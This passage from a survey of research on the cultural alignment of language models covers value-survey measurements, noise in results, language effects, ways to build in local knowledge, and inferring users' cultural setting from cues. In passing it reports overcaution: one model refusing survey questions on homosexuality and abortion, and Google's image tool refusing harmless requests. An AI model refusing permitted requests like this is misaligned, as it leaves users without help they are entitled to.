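*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this kind of research. Stability means that a model's agreement with a culture doesn't depend on how the test is laid out. Extrapolability means that agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a particular culture. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

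To test whether models' answers were stable, Khan and colleagues took 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114.

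Khan and colleagues also tested stability without asking the models about values. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated 600 of these pairs. The ratings shifted when the researchers asked for a comparison instead of separate ratings, changed the number of points on the scale, asked for reasons first, or cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Preferences about power distance hardly changed, but those about long-term orientation changed a lot. The three roles aren't as interchangeable as the researchers assume, since a career coach might reasonably like a bolder letter than a hiring manager would.

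To test extrapolability, the researchers used the questionnaire of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which measures six dimensions of national culture. The models answered it as people from 65 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by all six dimensions, regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions, and checked whether the groups stayed the same. With only a few dimensions, the groups matched little better than chance. The same happened with real people's answers, so the problem lies more with short questionnaires than with the models. The models' result is also hard to interpret because each country's answers came from only one of the five models, so differences between countries are mixed with differences between models.

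The steerability test compared models' answers, given in the role of each nationality, with those of real people in the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimized prompt with examples of real answers reduced this ratio to 1.94. Another country's answers would therefore have been, on average, a better guide to Japanese opinion, for example, than a model's imitation. Some of the gap probably comes from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which stay nearer the middle of the scale. The result is also compatible with Tao and colleagues' finding that naming the country usually brings a model's answers closer to people's, but often not very close.

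Khan and colleagues then showed how easily a test's design can produce a striking finding. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, using forced-choice questions, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values with a four-point scale that had no neutral option, but when they added one, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Since direct questions often produce neutral or safety-oriented answers, it turns survey items into dilemmas with two options and makes the model pick one. Both designs are defensible, but forcing a choice measures which way a model leans when it has to choose, while offering a neutral option measures whether it will choose at all.

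When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options and recalculated each model's scores for all the countries, however, the new scores correlated with the old ones at between 0.966 and 0.997. This suggests that the overall pattern is steadier than single answers, at least when a model gives percentages instead of picking one option. It doesn't refute the stability result, because a model's answers can all shift while it remains closer to Americans than to Egyptians.

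### Separating noise from differences between models

In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map experiment with twelve models and 88 countries. They wanted to know how much of a model's position is noise, and they measured two sources of it separately. To measure chance variation, they asked each question ten times with the same prompt but different random seeds (the numbers that set off a program's random choices). To measure sensitivity to phrasing, they asked it with 30 prompts, ten wordings in each of three tones: neutral, friendly and combative. They also calculated how much the models' average answers differed from one another. For each model and question, these three standard deviations give a noise-to-signal ratio:

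$$NSR = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models, so a single run isn't enough to reliably tell that model from the rest. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.3 between seeds and by 0.6 between prompts, while the models differ by 0.8. Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together to be strict, so the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, and the question fails. If the two are independent, their combined size is the square root of 0.3² + 0.6², or about 0.67, and the same question passes with a ratio of 0.84.

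The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 testable combinations of model and question. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only one, but its rating of homosexuality differed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map and Qwen2.5-3B by 0.11. For comparison, naming the country reduced GPT-4o's average distance by 0.85 in the earlier study.

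Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one on national pride. These are among the questions on which societies differ most, so the map will become harder to use if safety training makes such refusals more common.

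Despite this noise, the ten remaining models were on the self-expression side, including four developed in China. GPT-4o's coordinates were (3.66, 0.18), fairly close to the (3.35, 0.50) that Nguyen and Ahmad take from Tao and colleagues. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that the lean may be partly due to the ten-question test itself, since training on Chinese text didn't move the Chinese models toward Chinese values. They asked the questions only in English, so they can't say whether those models would answer differently in Chinese.

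The noise-to-signal ratio can't test this shared lean, because it compares noise with the differences between *models*. If every model gave almost the same Western answer, those differences would be tiny and the ratio would be high, even though all the models were plainly far from Jordan. The 49 failures therefore greatly weaken claims that one model is more Western than another, but they hardly affect the claim that models in general lean Western.

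### Does speaking a language bring agreement with its speakers?

If a model acquired a culture's values by learning its language, developers could expect the problem to shrink as models became more fluent. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They told a model, in one of the four languages, to imagine surveying random people about a topic and to write their replies, rather than asking for its own opinion. Another model labeled each reply as for or against. The score is the rank correlation, across topics, between the share of imaginary people in favor and the share of real people in favor.

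They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The Gemma models with better language skills gave answers closer to the speakers' in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models agreed less with the speakers. With only three models in each family, a single odd model could produce or hide such a trend, but the results do show that better language skills don't always bring closer agreement. Even the best agreement scores were only around 0.4.

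A model's consistency, meaning how similar its results were when the researchers repeated a topic, predicted its agreement with real opinion better than its language skills did. This is partly because random noise lowers any correlation. If a model's repeated surveys correlate with each other at 0.25, one of them can't be expected to correlate with real opinion above about 0.5, however well the model represents the country on average. Some of the apparent disagreement with Danes or Brazilians may therefore come from this noise.

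The lean toward the United States also depended on the language. Five of the six models matched American opinion better than Dutch opinion when writing in Dutch. Three matched American opinion better than Danish opinion when writing in Danish, and none showed this lean in Portuguese. Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about language. Using the survey's own translations, they found that switching from English to a country's language raised agreement with that country in more than 82 percent of comparisons. GPT-4's score for China, for example, rose from 0.815 to 0.853. Asking in the local language therefore usually helps a little, but a model that gets better at a language doesn't necessarily match its speakers' opinions more closely.

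### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding is that models asked in English tend to answer like people in societies that value self-expression. This holds for models from several countries and across different wordings and tones. "Western" is too broad a word for this tendency, because the models' positions are consistent only on the horizontal axis, which measures self-expression. Four of the ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were on the traditional side of the vertical axis, while two small Qwen models were far more secular than the rest. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the countries closest to DeepSeek-R1 were the United States and Chile, followed by Slovakia and Mongolia, not all of which are Western.

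A model's exact position means very little. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, but a friendlier prompt can move some models by ten times that distance. The same caution applies to lists of nearest countries, such as Claude's, because their order could easily change with another set of questions.

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 short scenarios based on the map's two axes, each with two acceptable courses of action. The models' scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale when the researchers changed the topic, the model's role, the language or the randomness of the answers, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A carefully built test with many items can apparently give a repeatable ranking.

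The ranking may, however, reflect the order of the options rather than the models' values. Didenko and colleagues kept the two options in a fixed order, and the option that counted toward the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that tends to choose the second option would score high in every condition, so its rank would be stable whatever its values. The researchers report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have the details. Until someone repeats the test with the options swapped, the ranking shows that the models differ consistently, but it doesn't establish whether the difference is cultural.

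### Survey answers and ordinary use

People rarely ask an assistant survey questions, such as how happy it is on a scale from 1 to 4. Tao and colleagues point out that people's answers to value surveys correlate with how they behave, but that we can't assume the same of models. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They then turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, in which each option was an action that expressed a different value.

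The values that models endorsed in the questionnaire correlated only weakly (0.32) with the values they chose in the dilemmas. The correlation was 0.41 for 47 Americans who took both tests, so people aren't much more consistent. For models, the questionnaire was also less reliable than the dilemmas, since rewording the prompt changed questionnaire results by 9.3 percent on average and dilemma results by 2.5 percent.

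All ten models, American and Chinese, made nearly identical choices in the dilemmas, with correlations of at least 0.99, and the average of the human participants matched them just as closely. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a convergence of values. It could also mean that in many of the dilemmas one action was more sensible than the others, in which case the choices would be weak evidence of anybody's values.

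*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which covers 12 cultures and 11 topics, also reports that six models' stated values were a poor guide to the actions they chose. Didenko and colleagues cite the STONIC study, in which each model filled in a values questionnaire and responded to situations in its own words. The median correlation between the questionnaire answers and the free-text responses was 0.04. This is a bad sign for surveys, because free text is much closer than a choice between options to what an assistant writes for its users.

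The surveys agree with the audit of advice in one respect, since advice in English also leaned toward the individual. But a lean shared by many models is much easier to predict than how one model will behave with one group of users. None of these studies tested whether a model that scores closer to Jordanians on the surveys also gives them better advice, which a developer choosing an assistant for Jordan would want to know.

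## Ways of building cultural knowledge into a system

A developer who wants an assistant to serve Jordanians better can intervene at any stage of making it. The earliest and by far the most expensive option is to change the text the model learns from in pretraining. The last and cheapest is to write "answer as someone in Jordan would" above the user's question. Some methods give the model information it lacks, while others only change which information it uses.

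### Local text in pretraining

A developer can pretrain a new model on a collection with plenty of local text, or continue pretraining an existing model on such text. The second approach is common because companies give away capable models trained mainly on English text.

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compares continued pretraining on Japanese with including a large amount of Japanese in pretraining from the start. It measures training computation as a model's number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of text it was trained on. Continued pretraining raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on one test of Japanese culture from 27.5 to 65.5. Sarashina2.2, which was trained on a large amount of Japanese from the start, scored 68.2 with 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B, a general model more than ten times its size, scored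 48.4.

Across all the models, scores on translated tests of math and general knowledge rose with the total cost of training. Scores on Japanese culture followed only the part of the cost that went to Japanese text, *C*:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b \log C$$

The relationship is logarithmic, so if doubling the amount of Japanese training adds five points, adding another five requires doubling it again. The fit is loose, explaining 57 percent of the variation among models that different companies built in different ways.

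Takase and Honda conclude that continued pretraining has no cost advantage over training from scratch. This holds for the cultural scores, but a developer who starts from Llama also gets reasoning ability that Meta has already paid for, so continued pretraining should still be much cheaper overall. However, it can damage that ability. One Japanese adaptation of Qwen2.5-32B improved on all three cultural tests, but its score on math problems in Japanese fell from 76.0 to 32.8.

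The benefit of local text extends beyond Japanese. *MSQA* (2026) tests knowledge of local facts and compares a French-oriented model with a general Qwen model of the same size. The French-oriented model answered 13.1 percent of the questions correctly and the Qwen model 3.6 percent. The relative gain is large, but a model that gets almost seven out of eight questions wrong is still an unreliable source of facts about France.

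Adding text in a language also doesn't guarantee text about the right place. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of training data by subject, place and cultural content. In the Arabic documents, the five places that came up most often in cultural passages were Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Iraq and Syria, which leaves out Jordan. In the Spanish documents, Spain came up more than twice as often as Mexico, though Mexico has far more people.

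### Local examples and ratings in post-training

Post-training takes much less computing than pretraining, so a university or a small company can afford it. However, the examples developers normally use contain little about culture. Sahu and colleagues labeled 65 percent of the pretraining documents as cultural, but only 12 percent of the requests in a popular set of example answers and under 1 percent of those in a set of reasoning problems. Math made up more than 40 percent of the example answers. The comparison probably exaggerates the drop, because the researchers labeled whole documents from pretraining but only the user's request from post-training, and a longer text is more likely to mention something cultural. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counted as cultural.

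Several groups in India have tried to make a local assistant by training an existing model further on Indian languages. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, compared six Indian models with six global ones. For four of the Indian models they could also test the global model it came from, using 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian culture:

| Global model | Indian version | Correct before | Correct after |
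|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

The Indian models also failed to reflect Indian opinion. In an international survey, 17 percent of Indians and 63 percent of Americans called military rule a very bad way to govern a country. Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 98 percent. Differing from public opinion isn't always a defect, and an Indian developer might be happy with this result, but the extra training had not made the model's answers representative of Indian opinion. Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text grounded in Indian life, especially in pretraining.

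Results for other languages are mixed. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) covers five models, each fine-tuned for a single language. All five handled questions in that language better relative to English, but only the Greek and Polish models gained cultural knowledge. The Persian and Arabic models had slightly less than general models. Based on experiments in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) reports that the same method of selecting training data can improve one model's cultural performance and worsen another's.

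Keeping only the cultural examples is a poor way to select training data. Sahu and colleagues started with 3.1 million examples, most of them translated from English, and fine-tuned a small multilingual model on only the 475,000 they had labeled as cultural. The model's accuracy rose by 0.2 points on questions of etiquette, but fell by 0.8 points on facts about everyday life and by 5 points on math.

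Keeping all the examples and attaching the labels to them worked better, because the model learned to write down details such as the subject and the country before its answer. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised accuracy on etiquette by 8 points and on a test of social bias by 6, but lowered accuracy on everyday facts by 1. This pattern makes sense because a label adds no information about any culture, but probably helps a model detect that culture matters to a question.

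Ratings are the other ingredient of post-training. The earlier experiment with 17 reward models suggests that culturally better ratings produce culturally better assistants, but ratings from people in many countries are expensive. PRISM, whose ratings come from an international group, has about 8,000 entries. UltraFeedback, a more popular dataset with 64,000 requests, uses ratings from an AI.

### Training on invented conversations

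Developers can also have models write the training examples. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) bases its method on the idea that people learn a culture by imitating others and understanding their intentions. GPT-4 adapted social situations to different countries, for example by moving a scene from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then played the people in each scene, each with goals hidden from the other. GPT-4 filtered out poor conversations, and a model noted the intention behind each remark, such as showing humility toward someone senior. The researchers then trained smaller models on the conversations and the intentions.

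To test the result, the researchers gave each model the profiles of 1,000 real survey participants from each of five countries (Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico) and had it answer 44 World Values Survey questions as each person. They compared the model's answers with the real ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the *M* questions:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P_i(k)\,\log\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)}$$

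Here *P* and *Q* are the two sets of answers, and each term uses the share that chose option *k* on question *i*. The result is 0 when the two sets match and increases as they differ more. Training lowered it from 0.60 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, with the largest improvement for Germany. Five other models also improved, though Mistral 7B hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse.

Even the gains are hard to interpret because the method is partly circular. The role-play instructions drew on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which comes from the World Values Survey, and the same survey then served as the test. The small models may therefore have learned a summary of the survey. Nobody from the five countries took part in the conversations either, so the small models imitated one American model's portrayal of how Chinese or Mexican people talk.

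Examples written by a model can also teach an assistant to avoid the question. For *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) built a set of 1,500 English requests with model answers. They sorted existing prompts by UNESCO's categories of culture, had a small Llama model write more for the rare categories, and had GPT-4.1 answer them all. The same Llama model then checked that each answer was helpful, harmless and honest. One example is the question "Should alcohol be served at all family gatherings?" They recommend answering that practices vary and that a respectful approach considers everyone's preferences. That answer is true everywhere, but it doesn't tell a host in Amman whether to serve alcohol.

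The set is also lopsided. Two categories of festivals account for 771 of the 1,500 items, while opera and historical sites have one each.

Kashyap and colleagues report that "culturally fine-tuned models" reduce cultural failures by 18 percent. These models are CultureLLM and CulturePark, which other researchers made in 2024, so the figure is evidence for the older training data, not the new examples. On the new test, 36 percent of CulturePark's answers contained at least one cultural error, such as a stereotype or a norm from the wrong culture, compared with 55 percent for Qwen3-8B. Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model from the same year, scored slightly higher overall than CulturePark. A small team may therefore gain as much by switching to a stronger general model as by fine-tuning a weak one on cultural examples.

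### Looking up local sources

Retrieval adds information when a user asks a question, without changing the model. The system turns the question into a search, finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. A developer can correct or update the sources without retraining the model, but every question now requires a search and gives the model more text to process.

In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) tested two sources of cultural knowledge, a knowledge base assembled from four collections of cultural facts and Google Search, which they could combine only with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Search helped Gemini more. When asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, Gemini without search chose Real Madrid over "coffee", apparently missing the reference to Ethiopian Coffee, a football club. With search it answered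 correctly, and its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia rose from 60 to 74 percent. The knowledge base helped less because it lacked many of the facts. A quarter of the entries in one of its collections were about the United States.

Searching the web also brought in stereotypes. In another test, the model read a description such as "a fighter" and had to choose the person's nationality from four options or say it was unsure, which was the only correct answer. Gemini picked a nationality considerably more often with search than without it. *MSQA* likewise reports that general web search doesn't consistently close gaps in cultural knowledge, and recommends connecting models to authoritative sources in the local language.

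In the most informative part of the study, nine evaluators from each of ten countries rated how culturally informed Gemini's stories about their country were. Neither source made a significant difference to the ratings. Some stories with retrieval mentioned more local dishes and games, but with search the model sometimes summarized what it had found instead of telling a story, which lowered its ratings. The researchers tested only small models of that period, and newer ones may write better stories from the same material.

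Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that knowing facts about a culture differs from writing like someone who has lived in it. For an assistant that gives advice, the related distinction between supplying facts and choosing a frame matters more. The frame is the set of assumptions behind an answer, such as who should decide, which options are open and what a good outcome would be. For example, when the father asks when his son should move out, an assistant can look up the age at which young Jordanians leave home, quote it correctly, and still treat a son who stays as a problem to solve.

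Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, likewise argues that retrieval can give a model accurate facts about the customs of Hakka, a minority language and culture in Taiwan, without correcting an unsuitable way of presenting them. Chang proposes that communities should also have the authority to correct a system and to decide how others may reuse their material. So far, no experiment supports the proposal.

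### Steering the model's internal activations

GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but correctly answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* calls this difference the explicit–implicit localization gap. To measure it, the researchers asked seven models questions about things like likely names and cities, each with two possible answers, one of them American. They compared accuracy when an English prompt began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" with accuracy when only the language of the question, such as Turkish, hinted at the country.

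The gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It averaged 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 20 for the much larger 70B version. For Aya 8B in Bengali it reached 68, even though Aya was designed to be multilingual. The models therefore contained much of the information but did not use it.

Naming the country has a drawback, however. The researchers had five models write each of 24 short stories 30 times and measured how similar the versions were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Naming the country raised the average similarity for every model, from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. Another model also rated the stories with a named country as more stereotyped.

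Steering is an attempt to get the local answer without this side effect. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer uses. The researchers recorded the activations *h* at one layer for prompts that named a country and for the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{country named}} - \bar{h}_{\text{not named}}$$

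When the model later answers a prompt that doesn't name the country, the program adds this vector to the activations at that layer for each new word:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength. To find the right layers, the researchers copied activations from a prompt with cultural information into one without it and checked where the answer became local. In Gemma 2 9B, this happened between layers 23 and 30. These are the shares of answers that suited the local culture:

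| Questions | Country not named | Steered | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by a model | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| CulturalBench, from earlier research | 75% | 77% | 86% |

Steering worked well for guessing a city, but on the two sets of questions about culture it had only about a fifth of the effect of naming the country. A vector derived from questions about names also helped with the other tasks, and an average of the vectors for other countries moved answers somewhat toward the country of the prompt's language. A model may therefore have a general way of adapting to a place, as well as knowledge about particular places.

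The steered Gemma model's stories were nearly as varied as those written when no country was given. Its Turkish stories had a similarity of 0.411, compared with 0.396 when no country was given and 0.434 when the prompt named Turkey. The judging model also rated steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those written with a named country. Part of this advantage could come from steering having a weaker effect, since it also made fewer answers local. A fair comparison would use a steering strength at which both methods produce equally local stories, with Turks judging them.

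Steering needs no training, and computing a vector takes little more than running the model on a set of paired prompts. But steering requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents an assistant from OpenAI or Anthropic generally can't use it. Someone also has to choose how strongly to apply the vector.

### Written instructions

Adding a sentence to the prompt takes little effort and can be done with any assistant, so many studies use it as the standard remedy. Its results are uneven. Tao and colleagues found that naming the country moved GPT-4o's survey answers much closer to Jordan's but further from Finland's. When Agarwal and colleagues told models to answer as an average person in India, the global models moved about 20 percent closer to India on the same map, and the Indian models only 6 percent. The same kind of instruction made the models less accurate on questions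 about both Indian and American culture. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych found that naming only the culture gave a worse match than a detailed profile for six of seven models.

An instruction can change the perspective of an answer, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. It also doesn't specify how an average Indian differs from other Indians, so the model has to fall back on whatever it associates with the country. More detailed profiles have their own dangers, which are covered in the discussion of stereotyping.

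A company can also build a rule into a product where users can't see it. The best-known failure of this kind was a feature for generating images of people, which Google added to its Gemini app in February 2024 and switched off about three weeks later. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Google has users all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as people in a particular historical setting. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

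Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which leaves open whether Google had trained the model this way or added hidden words to users' requests. Either way, Google had a sensible default for requests that leave a person's appearance open, and the product mistakenly applied it to requests that had already determined the person's appearance. In a staff memo, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some of the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and changes to the launch process (Michigan Public, 2024).

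Text assistants can fail in the same way. A hidden rule such as "The user is in Kenya, so answer as a Kenyan would" may help with a question about wedding gifts in Nairobi, but it would be wrong when the same user asks how to behave at a wedding in Norway. The rule therefore needs conditions for when to ignore it, and whoever writes it has to think of them before users find the exceptions.

### YAQIN, a system designed with its users

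In all of these methods, a developer decides what a culturally suitable answer looks like. *YAQIN* (Zaraket and Mougenot, 2026) describes an attempt at Imperial College London to make that decision with users. YAQIN is a mental health app for Muslim women in the UK, with a chatbot and a journal. It is meant to help women prepare for therapy and does not replace a therapist.

The designers began by interviewing seven Muslim women, mostly students in their early twenties, and seven mental health experts, one of whom was also an Islamic scholar. One woman said a therapist might suggest moving out as a way to set boundaries with a mother, advice that made no sense to her, religiously or otherwise. More facts about Islam might not have helped such a therapist, who could know that Muslims value duty to parents and still regard distance from one's mother as the healthy outcome. Both groups said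 that a therapist of any background could be effective by treating the client's faith as meaningful.

The designers built this frame into the chatbot's instructions. Each reply had to contain an empathetic response, an explanation from psychology, a relevant passage from a commentary on the Quran, and a question for reflection. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, so the designers did not have to train one. Most of their effort went into spending time with users.

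Four Muslim women who had used mental health services then tried the chatbot in a 45-minute session, and one of the experts from the interviews tested it separately. The women liked its tone and that it explained a verse instead of just citing it. One asked for practical help, such as checklists and ideas for organizing her day. Another wanted the chatbot's questions to guide her toward something she could improve. The designers rewrote the instructions to include practical suggestions, more purposeful questions and simpler explanations of verses. They also added settings for tone and language, and a "faith-integration level" that sets the Islamic content to light, moderate or deep.

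The final version also uses retrieval. It searches a database of Islamic texts and the user's own journal entries, so a reply about anxiety can refer to something that went well last month. The women tested an earlier version without retrieval, and the paper describes no user test of the final one. The paper does describe how YAQIN helped "Maryam" and "Lina", but they are personas, users invented to help designers think through a product. Zaraket and Mougenot still plan to have scholars refine the religious guidance, which is important because a language model can misread scripture or make up a source.

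A study with four women and one expert can show that a design is promising and reveal some of its faults, but it can't show that the design improves mental health. The women were also similar to one another, and a retired woman who speaks mainly Bengali might want something different. The faith setting allows for some of this variety by letting each woman choose how much her religion should shape the answers. A general assistant given only the fact that a user is Muslim would have to guess how much she wants it to.

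## Working out a user's cultural setting from cues

YAQIN's designers knew whom they were building for, but a general assistant has to work out each user's setting from cultural cues, which are any hints in the conversation or the account. The language of a message is the most obvious cue, and spelling or vocabulary can narrow it down to a dialect. Users also mention towns, shops, prices and units, and write dates and phone numbers in their country's format. The account may add a name, a location and a record of earlier conversations.

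These cues are evidence of different things. Spelling mostly reflects where people went to school, a name reflects what their parents chose, and an internet address shows where their device appears to be. Suppose someone with an American internet address asks, "What colour should *vadai* be if I bake them, and how hot should the oven be?" The spelling is British, and vadai are Tamil lentil fritters. The user could be an engineer from Chennai who works in Texas, since Indian schools teach British spelling, or a Londoner visiting a sister in the US.

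For this question, the assistant doesn't need to know which. The oven is probably American, so its dial is in Fahrenheit whoever is cooking. If she asked what her mother-in-law would expect with the vadai, her location would matter much less than the family's habits. The relevant culture depends on the question, so storing one nationality for each user would sometimes mislead the assistant, even if the nationality were accurate.

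Models also respond differently to different cues for the same background, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). A test that uses only names therefore can't show how a model treats people who reveal their background through dialect. Such tests may also make names look more informative than they are. For example, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* kept only first names for which at least 90 percent of holders in North Carolina's voter records shared the same gender and ethnicity, except for the unisex names it used for non-binary users.

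### The CAPRI study

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, by Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, distinguishes between recognizing a user's background and acting on it. Its dataset, CAPRI, mostly tests models on measurement units. Countries standardize their units, so there is a right answer. Adapting units is also safer than adapting advice about how to live.

The researchers started with 172 pictures and had a model write three conversation templates for each: small talk, a search for information and a customer support exchange. They filled each template with details from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but left out the UK for distances and room sizes because the British mix metric and imperial units. This produced 4,992 conversations, of which 3,672 concern units or prices and the rest times of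 day or quantities. Each ends with a question about the picture, worded so that it doesn't give away a unit, such as what temperature a thermometer with two scales shows.

The six versions of each conversation differ as follows:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Null | Only the final question |
| Neutral | A whole conversation without cultural cues |
| One cue | The conversation up to the first cue, such as a name, then the question |
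| Two cues | The conversation up to the second cue, such as a phone number, then the question |
| Full | The whole conversation with both cues |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation plus "I am from" and the country |

Ideally, a model would not settle on one country and forget the others. It would consider every possible background *B*, work out how likely each answer *y* would be for that background, and weight the results by how probable the background is given the conversation *X*:

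$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_B P(y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X)$$

In the vadai example, suppose the cues give a 70 percent chance that the cook is in the United States and a 30 percent chance that she is in India, and that Fahrenheit would suit 95 percent of American cooks and 10 percent of Indian cooks (all these numbers are invented). The probability that Fahrenheit is right is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.70. If she then mentions an order from Flipkart, an Indian shopping site, the chances might change to 20 percent for the United States and 80 percent for India. The probability that Fahrenheit is right would fall to 0.27, making Celsius the better guess.

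The models were far better at recognizing a user's background than at adapting their answers to it. Without cues, they almost never named the right country. With one cue they did so about 80 percent of the time, and with two almost always. Their choice of unit was right 30 to 60 percent of the time at the start and improved much more slowly. The prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain the failure. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model except Llama 3.2 11B.

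Most of the countries use metric units, so a program that ignored the conversation and always answered in metric units and dollars would be right 74 percent of the time. A score near that level is therefore no evidence that a model used the cues. People also found the task harder than it looks. Annotators who had lived in the countries played the chatbot and chose a fitting unit 91 percent of the time, but only 75 percent of the time when the imagined user was American. These figures overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers first removed annotators who were mostly wrong.

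Reasoning closed most of the gap. Models did better when they could reason before answering, and better still when told to infer the user's background first. With that instruction, the best models chose units about as accurately as they recognized countries. Small models still struggled. The largest Gemma 4 model explicitly connected the background to its answer in 93 percent of cases, while the smallest did so in 3 percent. The only commercial model in the study was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a light model built for speed, so assistants that routinely reason at length may do better.

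Without any cues, the models most often declined to name a country. When they did name one, it was usually the United States, which Qwen3-VL 32B chose 94 percent of the time. Yet they preferred metric units, which Americans mostly don't use. Their prices did fit an American user, and Gemini always gave them in dollars. Word frequency on the web explains some of this. In a large collection of web text, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other tested currencies combined, and metric units were more common than imperial ones for distance and temperature. For speed, though, about 70 percent of the mentions were imperial. A model's answers apparently don't all assume the same user, which fits the earlier finding that models draw examples from Japan while expressing opinions closest to America's. Asking a model to guess where its user lives is therefore a poor test of its defaults.

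The questions about time and quantity show how easily a changed answer can be mistaken for adaptation. Answers for different countries diverged more as cues accumulated. But in Gemini's answers for ten pictures of clocks, a single cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, because the model reacted to getting a cue, whichever country it pointed to.

All the main conversations were in English. In a small test, the researchers translated the price conversations into French, Korean and Portuguese, and Qwen easily recognized the country from the language alone. It still quoted prices in dollars 29 percent of the time when it saw only the final question, and 5 percent of the time with both cues. Recognizing the country is harder in real use, because a message in French could come from Dakar or Montreal, while France is the only French-speaking country among the ten studied.

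### An estimate that changes during the conversation

Each CAPRI user has one fixed country. *Don't Box Me In* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead presents DyCAC, a system that treats cultural background as an estimate and revises it after every message. DyCAC works with existing models and needs no training. It describes each country by its scores, from 0 to 100, on Hofstede's six dimensions, such as power distance and individualism.

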